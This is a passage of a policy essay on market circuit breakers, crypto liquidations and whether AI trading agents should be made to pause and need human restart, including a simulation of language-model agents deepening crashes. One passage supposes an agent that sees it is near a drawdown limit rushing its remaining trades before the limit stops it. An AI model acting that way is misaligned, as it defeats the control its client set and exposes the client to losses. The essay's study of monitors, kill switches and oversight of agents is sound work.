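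Regulators reached these numbers by trial and error. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), the first version, approved in 1988, stopped trading for an hour if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points. As the index rises, a fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage fall. By October 1997 the limit was 350 points, and a fall of only 4.5% triggered it. Trading resumed after half an hour, and the market soon hit the second limit, at a total fall of 7%. The SEC then approved percentage limits starting at 10%. These proved too loose in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the market fell 9% and rebounded without a halt. The current thresholds date from 2012.

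LULD works differently because its limits move with the price. For most large companies' shares, the limits are 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. They are 10% for most smaller companies and wider for shares at $3 or less. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody can trade them below $95 or above $105. When the lowest price any seller is asking drops to $95, the share enters a "limit state". If buyers take the shares offered at that price or the sellers cancel their offers within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it.

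Most limit states end without a pause. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) lists 97,195 limit states in 2025, of which about 11% led to pauses. There were 10,763 pauses, or 43 per trading day, 22.5% more than in 2024.

A moving band does not stop a steady fall. If a share drops 1% a minute for half an hour, it ends down 26% but stays only about 3% below its five-minute average, so it never touches a 5% band. The band also failed to trip in any of the headline crashes that Wang and Saxena simulated. A client's own loss limit covers this gap because it measures the total fall.

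### The reopening auction

A halt would achieve little if trading restarted with a scramble. Instead, the exchange collects orders during the halt and matches them in an auction at a single price. Suppose a share last traded at $95, and these orders are waiting when the halt ends:

| Price | Shares buyers want at this price | Shares sellers offer at this price | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
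| $94 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| $92 | 700 | 600 | 600 |
| $90 | 1,200 | 300 | 300 |

The auction price is $92 because the most shares can trade at that price. Every buyer and seller in the auction gets it, including a buyer who would have paid $94 and a seller who would have taken $90.

On the NYSE's main exchange, a designated market maker can set the auction price by hand if necessary. On two of its sister exchanges, software looks for a price within set limits. If there isn't one, it widens the limits and tries again five minutes later. A share that has not reopened by 3:50 p.m. stays halted until the closing auction.

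An exchange halt does not pause the agent. The listing exchange still accepts new orders for the auction, and NYSE does not cancel market orders already waiting. If the example client's agent sent a market order to sell $30,000 of a share fund just before a halt, the order could fill at whatever price the auction sets. But the exchange accepts cancellations throughout the halt, so the client or the broker has at least 15 minutes to withdraw the order.

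### March 2020

Market-wide halts under the current rules have occurred on only four days, all in the first weeks of the Covid pandemic. The times below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Exchanges set up the group, with advisers from large trading firms, to study these halts.

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
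| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically. Trading in all of the more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped on time, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Some options trades still went through, and the exchanges cancelled about 5,000 of them.

The working group concluded that the halts had a calming effect and caused no harm. The SEC accepted that they had caused no apparent harm but found the evidence of calming "not conclusive". The SEC's caution seems right, because the index closed below its halt level on three of the four days, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without a halt.

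Academic evidence on market-wide halts is mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the halts raised volatility just after reopening and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. They also increased trading and drew buyers to the shares that had fallen furthest. An agent that resumes in the first minutes after a halt may therefore get poor prices even if the halt helped the market.

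### Whether an approaching halt makes traders sell

Critics of circuit breakers worry about a "magnet effect". A trader who expects a halt soon may sell now for fear of being locked in, and those sales push the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt.

China's experience in January 2016 is the usual example. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 share index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the breaker's first day in use, and again on 7 January. The second time, the fall reached 7% within about two minutes of reopening, and the trading day lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the breaker from the next day, acknowledging that it had some magnet effect.

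The narrow gap between the thresholds was probably part of the problem. After China's first halt, a further fall of only 2.1% closed the market for the day. In the US, prices have to fall another 6.5% after the first halt to trigger the second, which lasts 15 minutes. Frightened investors in China therefore had much more reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. But the market was already falling for other reasons, so it is impossible to tell from the two episodes how much of the selling the breaker caused.

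The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body for exchanges, studied the US trading halts of March 2020. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive selling just before the halts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. However, three of the four halts came within six minutes of the open, one after a single second, so there was very little trading beforehand to study.

South Korea's exchange triggered its tenth circuit breaker of the year on 6 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) gives the thresholds as falls of 8%, 15% and 20%. The first two stop trading for 20 minutes, after which a ten-minute auction is held, and the third closes the market for the day.

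Korea also has a milder measure, the "sidecar", which stops only program trading, usually computer-placed orders for whole baskets of shares. *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that the sidecar lasts five minutes and starts when futures on the main share index fall 5% for at least a minute. This is the closest these markets have to a pause aimed at software, although an agent selling one fund for one client might not count as program trading.

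The sidecar has not reliably prevented larger falls. On 28 July it tripped early in the morning, and the full circuit breaker followed. On 6 November the full halt came first, and Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that the sidecar tripped at 9:34 a.m., shortly after trading resumed.

A similar effect could arise inside a single account. An agent that can see it is close to a 10% drawdown limit might rush through its remaining trades before the limit stops it. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a client could reduce the risk by hiding from the agent how close it is to the limit.

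### When halts leave prices out of step: August 2015

Single-share pauses can cause trouble when they stop one security but not another that depends on it. In the first 15 minutes after US markets opened on 24 August 2015, more than 20% of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10% below their previous close, according to the SEC research note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The market-wide breaker did not trip, but LULD paused trading 1,278 times.

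InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports that more than 80% of those pauses involved exchange-traded products. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of securities but trade like a single share. Professional traders normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, nearly half of the shares that ETFs held had not started trading at the NYSE open, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Traders could not tell what the baskets were worth, and some ETFs fell much further than the shares they held.

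Market professionals agreed afterwards that the LULD rules needed changing but disagreed about how. One argument was that fewer pauses would let supply and demand correct prices sooner.

The danger for a client's agent is selling at a false price. Suppose a client has $300,000 in a share fund that briefly trades 20% below the value of its holdings. The apparent loss of $60,000 would set off a loss trigger. If the trigger forced a sale, the pricing error would become a real loss. Pausing new orders would do no harm in this case. Before selling a fund, an agent should check whether the fund or many of its holdings are halted and, if so, wait for a person.

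### Shares at night

US exchanges were due to begin overnight trading late on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Protections are weaker at night. Under the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), most shares have a 20% band from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., and hitting it does not cause an automatic pause.

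Each band starts from two prices, the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. Suppose a share closes at $100 and drops to $90 that evening after bad results. The upper limit is 20% above $100, or $120, and the lower limit is 20% below $90, or $72, so the share could lose a fifth of its value overnight without leaving the band. The listing exchange may choose to halt a share, but trading in it then stays stopped until the night session ends, so an agent halfway through a trade might have to wait hours to finish.

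In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver points out that the coordinated rules for shares and futures do not apply outside regular hours, and wants exchanges to extend them. Until exchanges do, a client could bar the agent from trading shares outside those hours.

### The missing market-wide counterparty

In US shares, the halting authority consists of the exchanges and a rule they have all adopted, rather than a single official. Each exchange watches the same index and stops its own market when the same message arrives. In March 2020, staff from the share and futures exchanges, their regulators and the clearing bodies joined a call before each halt and stayed on it until every share had reopened.

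Other markets lack what could be called a market-wide counterparty, a body that deals with every participant and can stop them all, set a common reopening price, and restart them together. One of these powers alone is not enough, because if a body could stop everyone but not set a price, participants would scramble to find one when trading resumed.

A market where nobody can halt all trading may still have a central clearing counterparty (a clearing house), which becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. The clearing house makes sure that traders get paid if the other side defaults, but it does not decide whether the market is open. Most interest-rate swaps, for example, go through clearing houses, but no one can halt trading in them everywhere. Conversely, a crypto exchange can stop all trading on its own platform without a separate clearing house.

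| Market | Who can stop trading | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Currencies | Each dealer or platform, on its own system | Every other dealer and platform |
| Over-the-counter bonds | Each dealer or platform; regulators may be able to suspend a particular bond | Private deals in other bonds, with no auction to set a common price |
| Crypto exchanges | Each exchange, for its own customers | The same token on every other exchange |
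| Decentralised exchanges | Whoever holds the pause power, if anyone does | Other pools, and the same token elsewhere |
| One client with several brokers | Each broker, for the accounts it holds | The client's other accounts |

In currency markets, a central bank can buy or sell to influence the price, but it cannot make dealers around the world stop quoting. When the Swiss central bank dropped its cap on the franc in January 2015, the market stayed open and the price jumped. In over-the-counter bond markets, trading can stop without a formal halt when dealers no longer answer requests for a price, and an agent gets no message that this has happened.

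An exchange halt stops trading in a bond ETF, but dealers can still trade the bonds it holds. The example client could therefore be unable to sell the $170,000 bond holding while the value of the underlying bonds keeps changing.

### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, after the US share market had closed for the weekend, President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell 14%, from about $122,000 earlier that day to about $105,000, and many smaller tokens fell much further. Over 24 hours, exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged positions held by about 1.6 million traders, according to the data company CoinGlass. That was the largest total on record, and the true figure was probably higher because some exchanges do not publish every liquidation.

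A trader who put down $12,200 to hold one bitcoin at $122,000 had 10:1 leverage, so a 10% fall used up the whole deposit. Exchanges sold such positions, and each wave of sales set off the next, as with the stop-losses described earlier.

Two further problems made the night worse for people who thought they were safe.

The first concerned the price of USDe, a token designed to stay at one dollar. It fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, while staying close to a dollar on some other markets. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own price, so a client who had deposited $20,000 of USDe had only $13,000 of collateral there, and Binance could close positions that other exchanges would have left open. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation, mostly to customers who had used USDe and two similar tokens as collateral.

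The second concerned hedges. When a losing trader's deposit runs out and the exchange can't sell the position at an acceptable price, it may close other traders' profitable positions on the opposite side. This is called auto-deleveraging, and several exchanges, including Hyperliquid, used it that night. Suppose a client's agent holds $50,000 of bitcoin on one exchange and has sold short $50,000 on another. A 14% fall costs $7,000 on the first and earns $7,000 on the second. If the second exchange closes the short position when the price is down only 8%, the client gains $4,000 there but loses $7,000 on the first exchange. The agent made no mistake, and neither exchange could see that one position hedged the other.

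If an authority could have halted the whole market, a halt might have given buyers time to arrive and exchanges time to correct the price of USDe. A halt by one exchange alone would have been much less useful. Suppose an exchange had stopped trading with bitcoin at $115,000 and reopened at $105,000. The trader with the $12,200 deposit would have been down $7,000 when the halt began and $17,000 when it ended, and the exchange would have had to cover the $4,800 that exceeded the deposit. Its customers would also have been unable to sell while everyone else could. Each exchange therefore has good reason to stay open, even if all of them would be better off stopping together.

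A common halt might not have helped either, since the tariff threat was real news and justified some of the fall. Bitcoin recovered part of its loss within hours, but neither that recovery nor those of March 2020 show what would have happened after a halt.

### Who can pause a decentralised protocol

A protocol is a set of programs on a blockchain that people use to trade or lend. Some protocols include an emergency pause, and others deliberately leave it out. The core contracts of Uniswap, the best-known decentralised exchange, have no pause function, so even their developers cannot stop a trade.

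Where a pause exists, a small group usually controls it through a shared multi-signature wallet, which acts only if enough of them approve. In the second version of Compound, a lending protocol, a "pause guardian" can stop new deposits, new loans and liquidations. It cannot stop withdrawals or loan repayments, and only a vote by holders of the protocol's voting token can lift the pause. This resembles the arrangement suggested earlier for joint accounts.

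These powers can also expire. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $100 million from Balancer, another decentralised exchange. Balancer's team paused the pools it could, but many older pools were past the period in which they could be paused.

Validators, the operators who run a blockchain, can sometimes stop the whole network. BNB Smart Chain's validators did this for several hours in October 2022, after an attacker created about $570 million worth of its token. A halt stops every protocol on the chain, including those that are working properly, but people can still trade the token on exchanges outside the chain.

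Hyperliquid has come closest to exercising all three powers of a market-wide counterparty, though only on its own platform. In March 2025 its validators voted to remove contracts on a small token called JELLY and closed every position at $0.0095, a fraction of the price elsewhere. The decision saved a fund run by the protocol from a heavy loss. Those who can stop a market and choose the price may also have money at stake, which is one reason exchanges' halt rules are automatic and public.

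A pause can trap the client as well. If a lending protocol stops repayments while the price of the collateral is falling, a borrower cannot reduce the loan and may be liquidated as soon as the protocol restarts. Before an agent uses a protocol, the client should know who can pause it and whether withdrawals would still work during a pause.

### One client, several brokers

A client with accounts at three brokers has the same problem on a small scale. Each broker can stop trading in the account it holds but cannot see the other two.

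If three brokers each allow the agent $75,000 of trades a day, the agent can trade $225,000 a day in total, or 45% of the example client's $500,000. An agent blocked at one broker can also place the same order at another. A transfer between brokers looks like a withdrawal at the first and a deposit at the second, so the client needs a single performance index for all the accounts.

Pausing only one account can be worse than pausing none. For example, a client may hold shares at one broker and the puts that protect them at another. If the second broker pauses the agent and the puts expire, the shares lose that protection, and the first broker has no reason to notice.

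Some program or person therefore has to watch all the accounts together. This monitor needs permission to read each account, cancel orders and cut off the agent, but not to trade or withdraw money. It should run separately from the agent, because a fault that affects the agent could otherwise disable the monitor too.

### What the mandate has to supply

An exchange's rulebook settles four questions that a client must otherwise answer in the mandate.

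| Question | US share exchanges | A client's mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who may declare a pause? | Nobody has to; the rule is automatic | The monitor, the client or a named deputy, each acting alone |
| Which price counts? | The S&P 500 index | The middle of three independent prices |
| How does everyone stop? | One message to every exchange | A tested procedure for each account |
| When can trading restart? | After at least 15 minutes, through an auction | When prices agree, the accounts match and a person approves |

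The mandate should say which accounts each kind of pause covers. If the agent is faulty, the pause should cover every account the agent can reach. If one exchange stops processing withdrawals, the pause may need to cover only that exchange and any hedges linked to it. The agent can ask for a pause but should not be able to refuse one.

Using the middle of three prices keeps one bad price from skewing the result. If three markets price USDe at $1.00, $0.99 and $0.65, the middle price is $0.99, while the average is $0.88. But an exchange liquidates positions at its own price. The monitor therefore needs the middle price to judge whether the client has really lost money, and the exchange's price to judge how close a position is to liquidation.

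To stop an agent trading through a broker, it may be enough to cut its connection and cancel resting orders. A crypto wallet takes more work because clients often give a protocol standing approval to take tokens from it. *Governed AI Agents in DeFi*, a guide from Deployflow, which sells such systems, warns that these approvals stay in force after the agent's software is shut down. It recommends replacing the agent's temporary keys, cancelling the approvals and rehearsing the procedure every quarter.

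Cancelling an approval is itself a blockchain transaction, so it costs a fee and may be slow when the network is busy. If the agent has the wallet's main private key, cancelling approvals will not stop it, because it can sign new transfers. The client would have to move everything to a new wallet. It is much better to give the agent a limited key that the client can revoke.

If an agent can trade every ten seconds and the client needs five minutes to stop three accounts by hand, the agent could place 30 more orders in that time. The client should normally stop the wallet first, because nobody can reverse its trades.

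A 15-minute wait makes sense on an exchange because it ends in an auction that produces a price. A client's pause doesn't end in an auction, so waiting alone doesn't show that it is safe to restart. The client could instead require the three prices to stay within 1% of each other for an hour and each exchange to complete a small withdrawal. These tests are in addition to the checks on the agent itself that any restart needs.

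### A crypto fall on a Saturday night

Suppose the example client has changed the mandate to allow 20% in crypto. A broker holds $400,000 in share and bond funds, a crypto exchange holds $60,000 of bitcoin, and a wallet holds $40,000 of a smaller token. One agent manages all three, and the client has set a loss limit of 5% on the total.

At 11 p.m. on Saturday in New York, bitcoin is down 15% and the token is down 40%. The client has lost $9,000 on bitcoin and $16,000 on the token, a total of $25,000, or exactly 5% of the account. The broker has seen no loss, so only a monitor that adds up the accounts can trigger the limit.

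Three exchanges show the same price for bitcoin, but the token's price comes from a single pool. If that price is false, the real loss may be only 1.8%. The mandate could allow a pause based on a single price, but not a sale, because a needless pause usually costs less than selling at a false price.

The monitor revokes the agent's key to the wallet, then cuts off the exchange and the broker. Pausing the broker account is useful even though the US share-price feed described by the SEC will not start again until 9 p.m. on Sunday. Crypto has fallen from 20% of the portfolio to 15.8%, so when the share market reopens, an agent left running could sell $20,000 of funds to buy more crypto in the middle of a crash.

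Everyone else can keep trading during the pause. The client's crypto is now worth $75,000, and its price keeps moving all night. The table shows what the client has on Sunday morning, counting both crypto and any cash from selling it, and ignoring fees.

| Instruction for Saturday night | Crypto falls another 20% | Crypto rises 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Sell half at 11 p.m. | $67,500 | $82,500 |
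| Sell everything at 11 p.m. | $75,000 | $75,000 |

None of these is right in both cases. During an exchange halt, the client could think for 15 minutes knowing that nobody was trading at a worse price. In a market where nobody can stop all trading, the client has to choose in advance, and the standing instructions apply if nobody answers the monitor's message.

It is more useful to limit how much the account can lose during a night without supervision. If crypto could halve overnight, a 20% holding puts 10% of the account at risk, and a client who finds that too much should hold less. Leverage needs a stricter limit. At 5:1, the 15% fall in bitcoin would have wiped out three-quarters of the deposit, and the exchange could have liquidated the position while the agent was paused. To survive a 40% fall, the client would have to keep leverage below 2.5:1.

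By noon on Sunday, the three bitcoin prices have agreed for an hour, a test withdrawal has gone through, and the monitor's records match every account. The client could then let the agent propose crypto trades for approval. The broker account can stay paused through Sunday night, when share prices can move 20% without an automatic halt. It can restart at 9:30 on Monday morning, when the market-wide circuit breakers and the narrower price bands apply again.

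## Should pauses and human reauthorisation be compulsory?

A regulator could require agents to pause when a trigger fires, require a person to restart them, or both. A ten-minute freeze that ends without human involvement would satisfy a rule that required only pauses. A rule that required only human restarts would affect only agents that a client, adviser or broker had chosen to pause. EU firms already face both duties in one narrow case, when a trading strategy has been repeated too many times.

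The argument for compulsion has five premises:

1. An agent can do serious harm before its client notices.
2. Measurable signs of trouble appear early enough to act on.
3. Pausing costs less than it saves.
4. A person who reviews a paused agent adds information that software lacks.
5. Firms and clients will not adopt enough safeguards unless the law makes them.

A compulsory pause can make sense even if premise 4 is false, but a compulsory human restart cannot.

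### Speed, warning signs and false alarms

Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew by almost $150 million a minute while its staff looked for the fault. Few agents that trade for clients could reach that scale, but many could trade for hours before anyone checked them, particularly overnight. The best objection to compulsory pauses and reauthorisation is that little money is at stake so far. Robinhood's agentic accounts hold about $1,200 to $1,700 on average, and an agent can trade only the money in its own account. This objection is weaker for a client whose adviser runs an agent over a $500,000 portfolio.

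Warning signs are less dependable. Limits on size and loss work well against orders with an extra zero or a runaway loop, but they caught none of AllPath's six incidents. They also produce many false alarms. At the rates assumed earlier, a compulsory trigger on 150,000 accounts, roughly the number Robinhood reported in September, would cause about 3,100 pauses on an average trading day, only about 140 of them for real faults. If each restart took the broker's staff ten minutes, the broker would need about 65 full-time reviewers.

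A trigger that fires less often would need far fewer reviewers. If it caught 60% of faults and fired on 0.1% of normal days, it would cause about 240 pauses a day, 90 of them for real faults, and five reviewers could handle them all. Any legal minimum should therefore be set at a level that agents rarely reach when they are working properly, and firms should be free to set tighter limits.

### What a pause costs and what a person adds

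The cost of a pause depends mostly on what the agent was doing. Interrupting the example client's rebalance cost $900, while letting the hedge expire cost $60,000. A law that only required brokers to stop all orders could do more damage than the fault it was meant to contain. Any law requiring pauses would also have to make somebody responsible for hedges and resting orders during the pause, as RTS 6 does for investment firms.

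A person can have information that the agent's software lacks, such as that the client has lost a job and needs cash. AllPath's operator also vetoed two proposals that had passed every automatic check. But people can approve things without proper scrutiny, as the Citigroup trader did. Legally requiring a person to press "Resume" is much easier than requiring them to consider the decision carefully.

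Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told central bankers in June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She added that current regulatory frameworks were not designed with autonomous agents in mind, and that more sophisticated governance and accountability may be necessary.

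This is a strong argument against making people approve every order. A busy agent would need hundreds of approvals a day, and its owner would soon stop reading the requests. The argument is much weaker against requiring a person to restart a paused agent, which Breeden did not discuss, because an agent that pauses five times a year needs only five decisions.

### Whether firms and clients would act unprompted

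Many systems lack safeguards that their makers could have added. Of the 22 options-trading systems in Wang and Saxena's survey that can place orders, 17 require no human step to do so. In their study of market crashes, Wang and Saxena also cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting protocols for their AI models. That figure covers AI of all kinds, so it is weak evidence about trading agents.

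One argument against compulsion is that brokers have their own reasons to be careful. Schwab and JPMorgan Chase block outside agents that log in as customers, and Robinhood turns approvals on by default for agents in its app. Compulsion also does not guarantee good controls. In 2024 ESMA and national regulators reviewed the pre-trade controls that EU firms must have. They found that most firms had them, but that how firms set them up and governed them varied widely and was "not always robust".

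The stronger reason to make pauses and human reauthorisation compulsory is that some of the harm falls on other people. A client deciding whether to pay for a safeguard will weigh their own losses, but has little reason to count the losses that the agent's sales cause to everyone else who holds the same share. Wang and Saxena simulate how large those losses could be.

### The FARSIGHT simulation

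FARSIGHT is Wang and Saxena's framework for rating the safety of trading agents. To estimate the harm that missing controls might cause, they measured how language models trade, then put hundreds of agents that traded the same way into a simulated market.

The measurements covered three models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 market snapshots, three times each, and had to buy, sell or hold. Every snapshot described a 300-share position and combined four things:

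- one of three large US stocks
- one of nine price changes over the previous five minutes, from −6% to +6%
- a position that was either new or already down 3%
- either no news or an unconfirmed report that regulators were investigating the company

All three models usually sold everything on the bad news, but without news they behaved differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

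The simulated market has one share, worth $100, and runs for an hour in one-second steps. Each second,

Price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

The effect of one share on the price, λ, starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold as the market becomes more volatile. "Value traders" push the price back towards $100 by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that level, and selling when it is above. Each agent starts with 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, about as long as a popular agent design took in the researchers' tests.

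These settings show why a client's incentives may be too weak. When one agent sells 300 shares in a calm market, the price falls by 12 cents, which costs the seller at most $36. If 399 other clients each hold 300 shares, their holdings together lose about $14,400 until the price recovers.

The researchers tested three shocks: the false news report, a steady sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and a sale of 220,000 shares in five minutes, which caused a crash about the size of the one in May 2010. They ran each of the main tests 50 times. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

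| Controls | False news report | Steady sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange price band only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Automatic order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits together | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The study's most striking result, the deepening of the crash from 9.2% to 17.3%, applies only to DeepSeek agents. With 400 Gemini agents the fall was 10.8%, and with 400 Luna agents it stayed at 9.2%, because Luna does not sell in response to a price drop alone. A rule that treated all agents alike would therefore restrict some that did no harm in this situation. After the false report, however, all three models caused falls of about 9.5%.

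The false report was much more likely to cause a flash crash when there were more agents. Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the report caused a flash crash in 2% of runs. This rose to 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more.

The simulated price band works like the US one described earlier. After the false report, it paused trading in none of the 300 runs, which covered all three models with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average price that sets the band fell along with the market. In the 2010-sized crash, the band paused trading about twice per run, but DeepSeek agents still made the fall worse.

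The order freeze blocks new orders from agents for ten minutes if the price falls unusually fast. The threshold is three standard deviations of the price's one-minute changes in a calm market. The check runs in ordinary code, so it doesn't wait for a model to finish reasoning.

The hard limits also run outside the model. They cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. On their own, they were less effective against the false report. In 6% of those runs, the market still crashed because the agents sold everything before any of them had lost 3%. These crashes are direct evidence against relying on loss triggers alone.

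The freeze also produced false alarms. In an hour without a shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average, and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations cut these figures to 0.2 and 1.5 while keeping most of the protection. Even 0.2 an hour is more than one false freeze per trading day. That may be acceptable if the pause ends after ten minutes, but it would be a serious nuisance if hundreds of clients had to restart their agents by hand each time.

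### What the simulation cannot show

The simulated market is small. Its 400 agents hold shares worth $12 million, and Wang and Saxena compare its depth to that of a thinly traded stock. At the average balance in Robinhood's agentic accounts, roughly 7,000 to 10,000 customers would have to put their entire balance into the same stock to hold that much. In markets two to ten times deeper, the number of agents needed for a crash grew in proportion. The results are therefore more of a warning about small companies' shares than about heavily traded ones such as Apple's.

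The agents are also unusually alike. When each agent traded on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, a false report crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% of runs with 600. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. Real customers use different models, hold different shares and write different instructions. It is uncertain how much this variety would help, since people also tend to buy the same popular stocks and read the same news.

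Some results look more reliable. Wang and Saxena resampled the models' answers to see how much chance had affected them, and in most cases 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the 2010-sized crash to between 15.8% and 18.1%. They also varied settings such as trading speed, market depth and the mix of models. In all 15 versions, the agents deepened the crash, and the freeze and hard limits together removed nearly all of that effect.

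But no version of the simulation tested human reauthorisation. The freeze ends automatically after ten minutes, and the whole simulation lasts an hour. If real agents resemble the simulated ones, the results support compulsory automatic pauses, but they give no evidence for or against compulsory human restart. The simulation also has only one share, so it cannot show what happens to a client whose hedge expires during the pause.

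### When many agents pause together

Pausing many agents slows a sell-off if they would have sold and speeds it up if they would have bought. Suppose other investors want to sell 100,000 shares and buy 80,000 at the current price. If the agents would have sold another 40,000, pausing them cuts the number of shares without a buyer from 60,000 to 20,000. If they would have bought 30,000, pausing them leaves 20,000 shares without a buyer, when all 100,000 could have been sold.

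The Gemini agents are a useful test of pausing because they sometimes bought after a fall. In the steady sale, the market fell 4.6% with 400 of them trading freely and 2.6% with the order freeze. Pausing them helped overall because the harm from their selling outweighed the benefit of their buying. The freeze and hard limits together cut these agents' trading in calm hours from 9.8% to 4.1% of their holdings per hour. Most of that drop came from the 300-share cap, which stopped them from adding to a full position. With a 600-share cap, they traded as much as they did without controls.

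None of these agents was a market maker, and the simulated value traders never withdraw under stress. In a real crisis, the firms that normally offer to buy may stop doing so. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, that AI agents could threaten the supply of liquidity. If market makers came to rely on similar agents and a common trigger stopped them all, sellers would find few buyers when they most needed them. EU market makers must have systems that let them meet their quoting agreements with trading venues, so a rule that forced their agents to stop could conflict with that duty.

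The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, is studying how agents behave as a group. Its *Project Logos* (2026), a partnership with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, simulates a market in which language models act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The experiments will examine how the models interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The project's poster lists two further aims that are relevant to pauses: to study how agents amplify stress, and to explore interventions that change their behaviour. The project is under way but has not reported results, so there is no evidence from it yet on whether mass pauses drain liquidity.

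Until there is better evidence, there is a good argument against giving every agent the same trigger. If the law paused every agent at a 3% loss and released them all ten minutes later, they would leave and return to the market together. A law could instead require each firm to have a tested trigger but let it choose the loss that sets it off. Restarts could also be staggered, since spreading out the agents' decisions greatly reduced crashes in the simulation. Requiring a person to approve each restart would also spread them out, because some people answer within minutes and others take days, but agents that would have bought might then stay out of the market for days.

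### The Bank of England's interest in market-wide guardrails

In a speech, Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide controls, "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden presented this as a question for research rather than a proposal. The same research could explore whether markets are already resilient enough and whether developers could build public policy aims into agents' objectives.

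In an April 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, the Bank of England said the risks from AI were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as financial firms deployed more of it. The committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected the accusation and pointed to its simulations, which will look for herding. By October the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

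A market-wide halt could apply to everyone, as existing circuit breakers do, or only to AI agents. Halting only agents would leave human buyers free to trade, but brokers would have to know which orders came from agents. India's order tags are one way to identify them. An agent-only halt would miss agents that log in with their owners' passwords or trade through crypto wallets. Neither kind of halt would replace controls on individual agents, because a single client's agent can empty an account without moving the market.

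### Where the rules stand

| | Compulsory blocks or pauses | Compulsory human decisions | Current position on AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Brokers with market access must reject orders that exceed credit limits or look like mistakes | A customer must name the person who has discretion over a brokerage account; clients who direct their own accounts need no such person | FINRA applies its existing rules; House Democrats have asked the SEC whether more is necessary |
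| UK | Firms that trade by algorithm need pre-trade controls and a kill function | A designated person authorises new algorithms and major updates | The Bank of England is studying market-wide guardrails |
| EU | Much the same as in the UK | Designated staff restart a strategy that has reached its repetition limit | ESMA applies the algorithmic trading rules to AI |
| India | Brokers must reject orders above ten a second unless they come from a registered algorithm | Providers must re-register a black-box algorithm when its logic changes | SEBI is preparing guidelines on AI |

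None of these rules sets a loss at which a client's agent must stop, and none requires a person to approve every order.

**United States.** On 23 June 2026, seven House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) sent the SEC 13 questions about agentic trading. They asked which safeguards the SEC requires or recommends, such as limits on funding, positions and order size, and procedures for approving trades. They also asked whether a client's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, whether similar agents could cause herding, and whether Congress needs to pass new laws. They did not ask about restarting an agent after a pause.

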